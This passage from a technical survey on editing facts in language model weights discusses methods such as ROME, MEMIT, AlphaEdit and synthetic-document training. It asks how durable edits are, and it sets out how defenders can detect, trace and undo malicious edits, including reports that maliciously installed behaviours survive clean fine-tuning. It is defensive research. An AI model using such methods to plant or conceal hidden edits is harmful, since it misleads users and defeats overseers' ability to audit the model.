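Older groups of edits had higher failure rates. When training repeatedly revisited every fact, the overall success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7%. The same change raised it from 41.1% to 100% on Mistral 7B and from 58.7% to 99.8% on Qwen2.5 7B.

Their method, LocFT-BF (localized fine-tuning with a breadth-first pipeline), makes two further changes. It updates the weights on groups of facts, which does less damage to the model's general abilities than updating on one fact at a time. It also trains only a small part of the network. The team tried 160 locations in Llama 3 8B, five in each of its 32 layers, and found that nearly any could hold the edits. They chose the MLP output matrix in layer 22 because it offered a good balance between learning the facts and preserving other abilities.

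LocFT-BF can write 100,000 facts and works on a model with 72 billion parameters. But Yang and colleagues measure success on the edited facts, success on rephrased questions and general ability, none of which shows whether edits survive later training on unrelated data. The 100,000 edits aren't indirect evidence of this either, because the researchers recommend adding new edits to the accumulated set and training on all of it again. The old edits last because the model is retrained on them, which doesn't happen when someone downloads the edited model and fine-tunes it on film reviews.

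Mixing edited facts into the fine-tuning data looks promising, based on the comparison of pipelines. LocFT-BF could also help settle whether MALMEN's edits lasted well because they were in late layers. Since LocFT-BF can edit almost any layer, researchers could write the same facts into layer 6 of one copy of a model and layer 22 of another, then fine-tune both on the same data. If the two sets of edits started with similar margins, any difference in survival would come from the layer.

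*Edit-then-Consolidate* (2025) adds a second stage of training after the edit to address the gap between high scores on standard tests and poor results in free writing. The first stage teaches the fact while limiting how much the model's outputs can change. The second uses reinforcement learning to reward complete written answers that use the new fact correctly. Although this second stage is a form of later training, it trains on the edited facts, so success after it is not evidence that an edit would survive training on something else.

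Synthetic-document training goes further. A language model writes many documents that take the new fact for granted, and the target model trains on them as ordinary text. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply models believe implanted facts by testing whether a fact carries over to related questions, whether it withstands challenges, and whether the model represents it internally as it does true facts. Facts implanted through synthetic documents often did well on these measures, while those implanted by editing the weights directly did not. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even with synthetic documents.

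These are plausible signs of a durable fact, and the documents supply the variety of wording that seems to have helped in Wen and Zhang's experiment. But none of the three measures tests whether the fact survives later unrelated training. Varied wording also did little to slow forgetting in the pretraining experiments by Chang and colleagues, which is some reason for caution. The method also loses much of editing's appeal, because it requires writing a large set of documents for each fact and training on them.

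### When is an edit gone?

Any method that makes a correction last could make a malicious edit last too. It is also hard to measure whether an edit has been removed, because a model can stop giving the edited answer while keeping much of the edit.

In the Windows Mobile example, "Apple" still had a probability of 12.6% at the first checkpoint where "Intel" was the top answer, compared with less than 10.7% in the original model. A retention test would have counted the edit as lost, although the edit may still have been making "Apple" more likely.

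A different prompt can then bring back the hidden answer. For example, an opening sentence can move the subject's key closer to the one the edit uses. The edited answer might also reappear in free writing or in answers to questions about a different relation. A removal test that uses only the original prompt would miss these cases.

In the reverse problem, called superficial editing, an edited model gives the new answer on standard tests but returns to the old one when a carefully chosen passage comes before the question. AlphaEdit and another editor, PMET, have this weakness despite nearly perfect success on the standard tests. The same weights can evidently hold both answers, and the prompt affects which one appears.

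This helps someone who wants to restore the original fact, because the model may still contain it. It also makes one correct answer after an attempted removal weak evidence that the edit is gone. A better test would compare the cleaned model with a copy that was fine-tuned but never edited. If the edit is gone, the target object should be about equally probable in both, across many wordings and opening passages. One could also train both models briefly on the target fact. If the cleaned model learned it much faster, some of the edit probably remained.

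### Finding and undoing an edit

Removal is easiest with a trusted copy of the original weights. Subtracting the original matrix from the edited one leaves exactly the change the editor made. For ROME, this change is a rank-one matrix, which ordinary full fine-tuning would be very unlikely to produce. For MEMIT, its rank is at most the number of facts in the batch.

The difference in weights can also help identify the subject of the edit. Its rows all point along C⁻¹k*, so multiplying by C gives the direction of the key k*. In the toy case, the row was (0.1, 0.9) and C had entries 9 and 1, so the product is (0.9, 0.9), which points in the same direction as the original key (1, 1). An investigator who estimates C from ordinary text could compare the recovered key with the keys of many candidate names. The key wouldn't identify the relation, but a few varied questions about the subject would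 often expose the target object, because ROME tends to make the model give that object in answers about other relations too.

This reasoning follows from the formulas and assumes that nobody has trained the model since the edit. After full fine-tuning, the difference also contains the changes from that training. If a rank-8 LoRA adapter has been merged into the same matrix as a ROME edit, the difference has rank at most nine, so the edit might still stand out if it is large compared with the adapter.

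Often a defender has no trusted copy of the original weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, which Youssef, Zhao and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026, addresses this case. They infer the edited object from the changed weights alone, without the editor's prompt. To reverse an edit, they break the edited matrix into components ordered by size and remove the largest ones, where a ROME-style change tends to concentrate. This requires no training and restored the original answer for most of the edits they tested. The largest components can also hold things the model needs, so a defender would have to check for damage elsewhere.

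The mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* is more general, as it also reversed over 70% of the edits it had not been trained on. A defender could therefore make harmless edits, train a mask to undo them and then apply it to an edit they know nothing about. The paper also uses the idea that edits suppress old facts to explain a known weakness of ROME and MEMIT. After an edit, a model may say that Apple developed Windows Mobile but still answer related questions from the old knowledge, which remains in the model.

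More than a quarter of new edits may still survive the mask, which is a high rate if even one is malicious. It is also unclear how well the mask works on edits that later fine-tuning has partly eroded, since their weights no longer have quite the form it learned to recognise. Independent replication would be valuable because Paul Youssef and Christin Seifert worked on this paper, the tracing study and the study by Cheng and colleagues.

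If the defender knows which fact is wrong, they can use an editor to write the original object back. This changes the answer but doesn't usually restore the original weights. Suppose a second ROME edit uses the same key and stores a value v₂. Substituting into the ROME formula gives

W'' = W + (v₂ − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The formula no longer contains the first edit's value, so the second edit completely replaces the first at that key. But W'' equals W only if v₂ is the value the original matrix returned. ROME instead searches for a value that makes the restored answer very probable. The original model gave "Microsoft" a probability of 25.8%, and a second edit could easily push it above 99%, with the same risk of "Microsoft" appearing where it doesn't belong.

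Reversing an edit with MEMIT is also difficult because each edit covers only part of the distance to its target, about 53% with the toy numbers used earlier. If a second edit aims exactly at the old value, it covers 53% of the way back, which leaves about a quarter of the change the first edit was meant to make.

An AlphaEdit edit can be even harder to reverse within the same editing session, because the formula protects the keys of earlier edits, including the edit that the user now wants to undo. For a single fact, let a = k*ᵀPk*. The first edit moves the output a/(1 + a) of the way to its target, but the reversal moves it only a/(1 + 2a) of the way back, which is always less than half. With a = 10, the first edit covers 91% of the distance and the reversal undoes 48% of that change. The user can avoid this by deleting the fact's key from the protected list before reversing the edit.

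To measure how completely an edit has been reversed, researchers need to compare the original, edited and reversed models. The easiest condition to meet is that the reversed model gives the same answer as the original to the edited prompt. The probabilities of other answers, and the answers about related facts, show whether the model has returned to its earlier state.

### Is fine-tuning enough to remove a malicious edit?

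Fine-tuning is an appealing defence because it requires no knowledge of the edit. But Cheng and colleagues' results show that it is unreliable as a general removal method. The highest EFR (the share of successful edits that stop working after fine-tuning) they report for GPT-J on zsRE is 25.27%, for 10,000 AlphaEdit edits after LoRA training, so about three-quarters of the successful edits still worked.

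Even if fine-tuning erased far more edits on average, a particular edit might survive. The surviving edits may be those with the largest margins, and an attacker has reason to make an edit strong. Li and colleagues reported in 2024 that some malicious behaviours installed by editing survived later fine-tuning on clean data.

A defender who suspects an edit should therefore repeat the fine-tuning from a trusted copy of the base model, if one exists. Otherwise, they could try tracing and masking before fine-tuning, while the changed weights still have the form those methods rely on.
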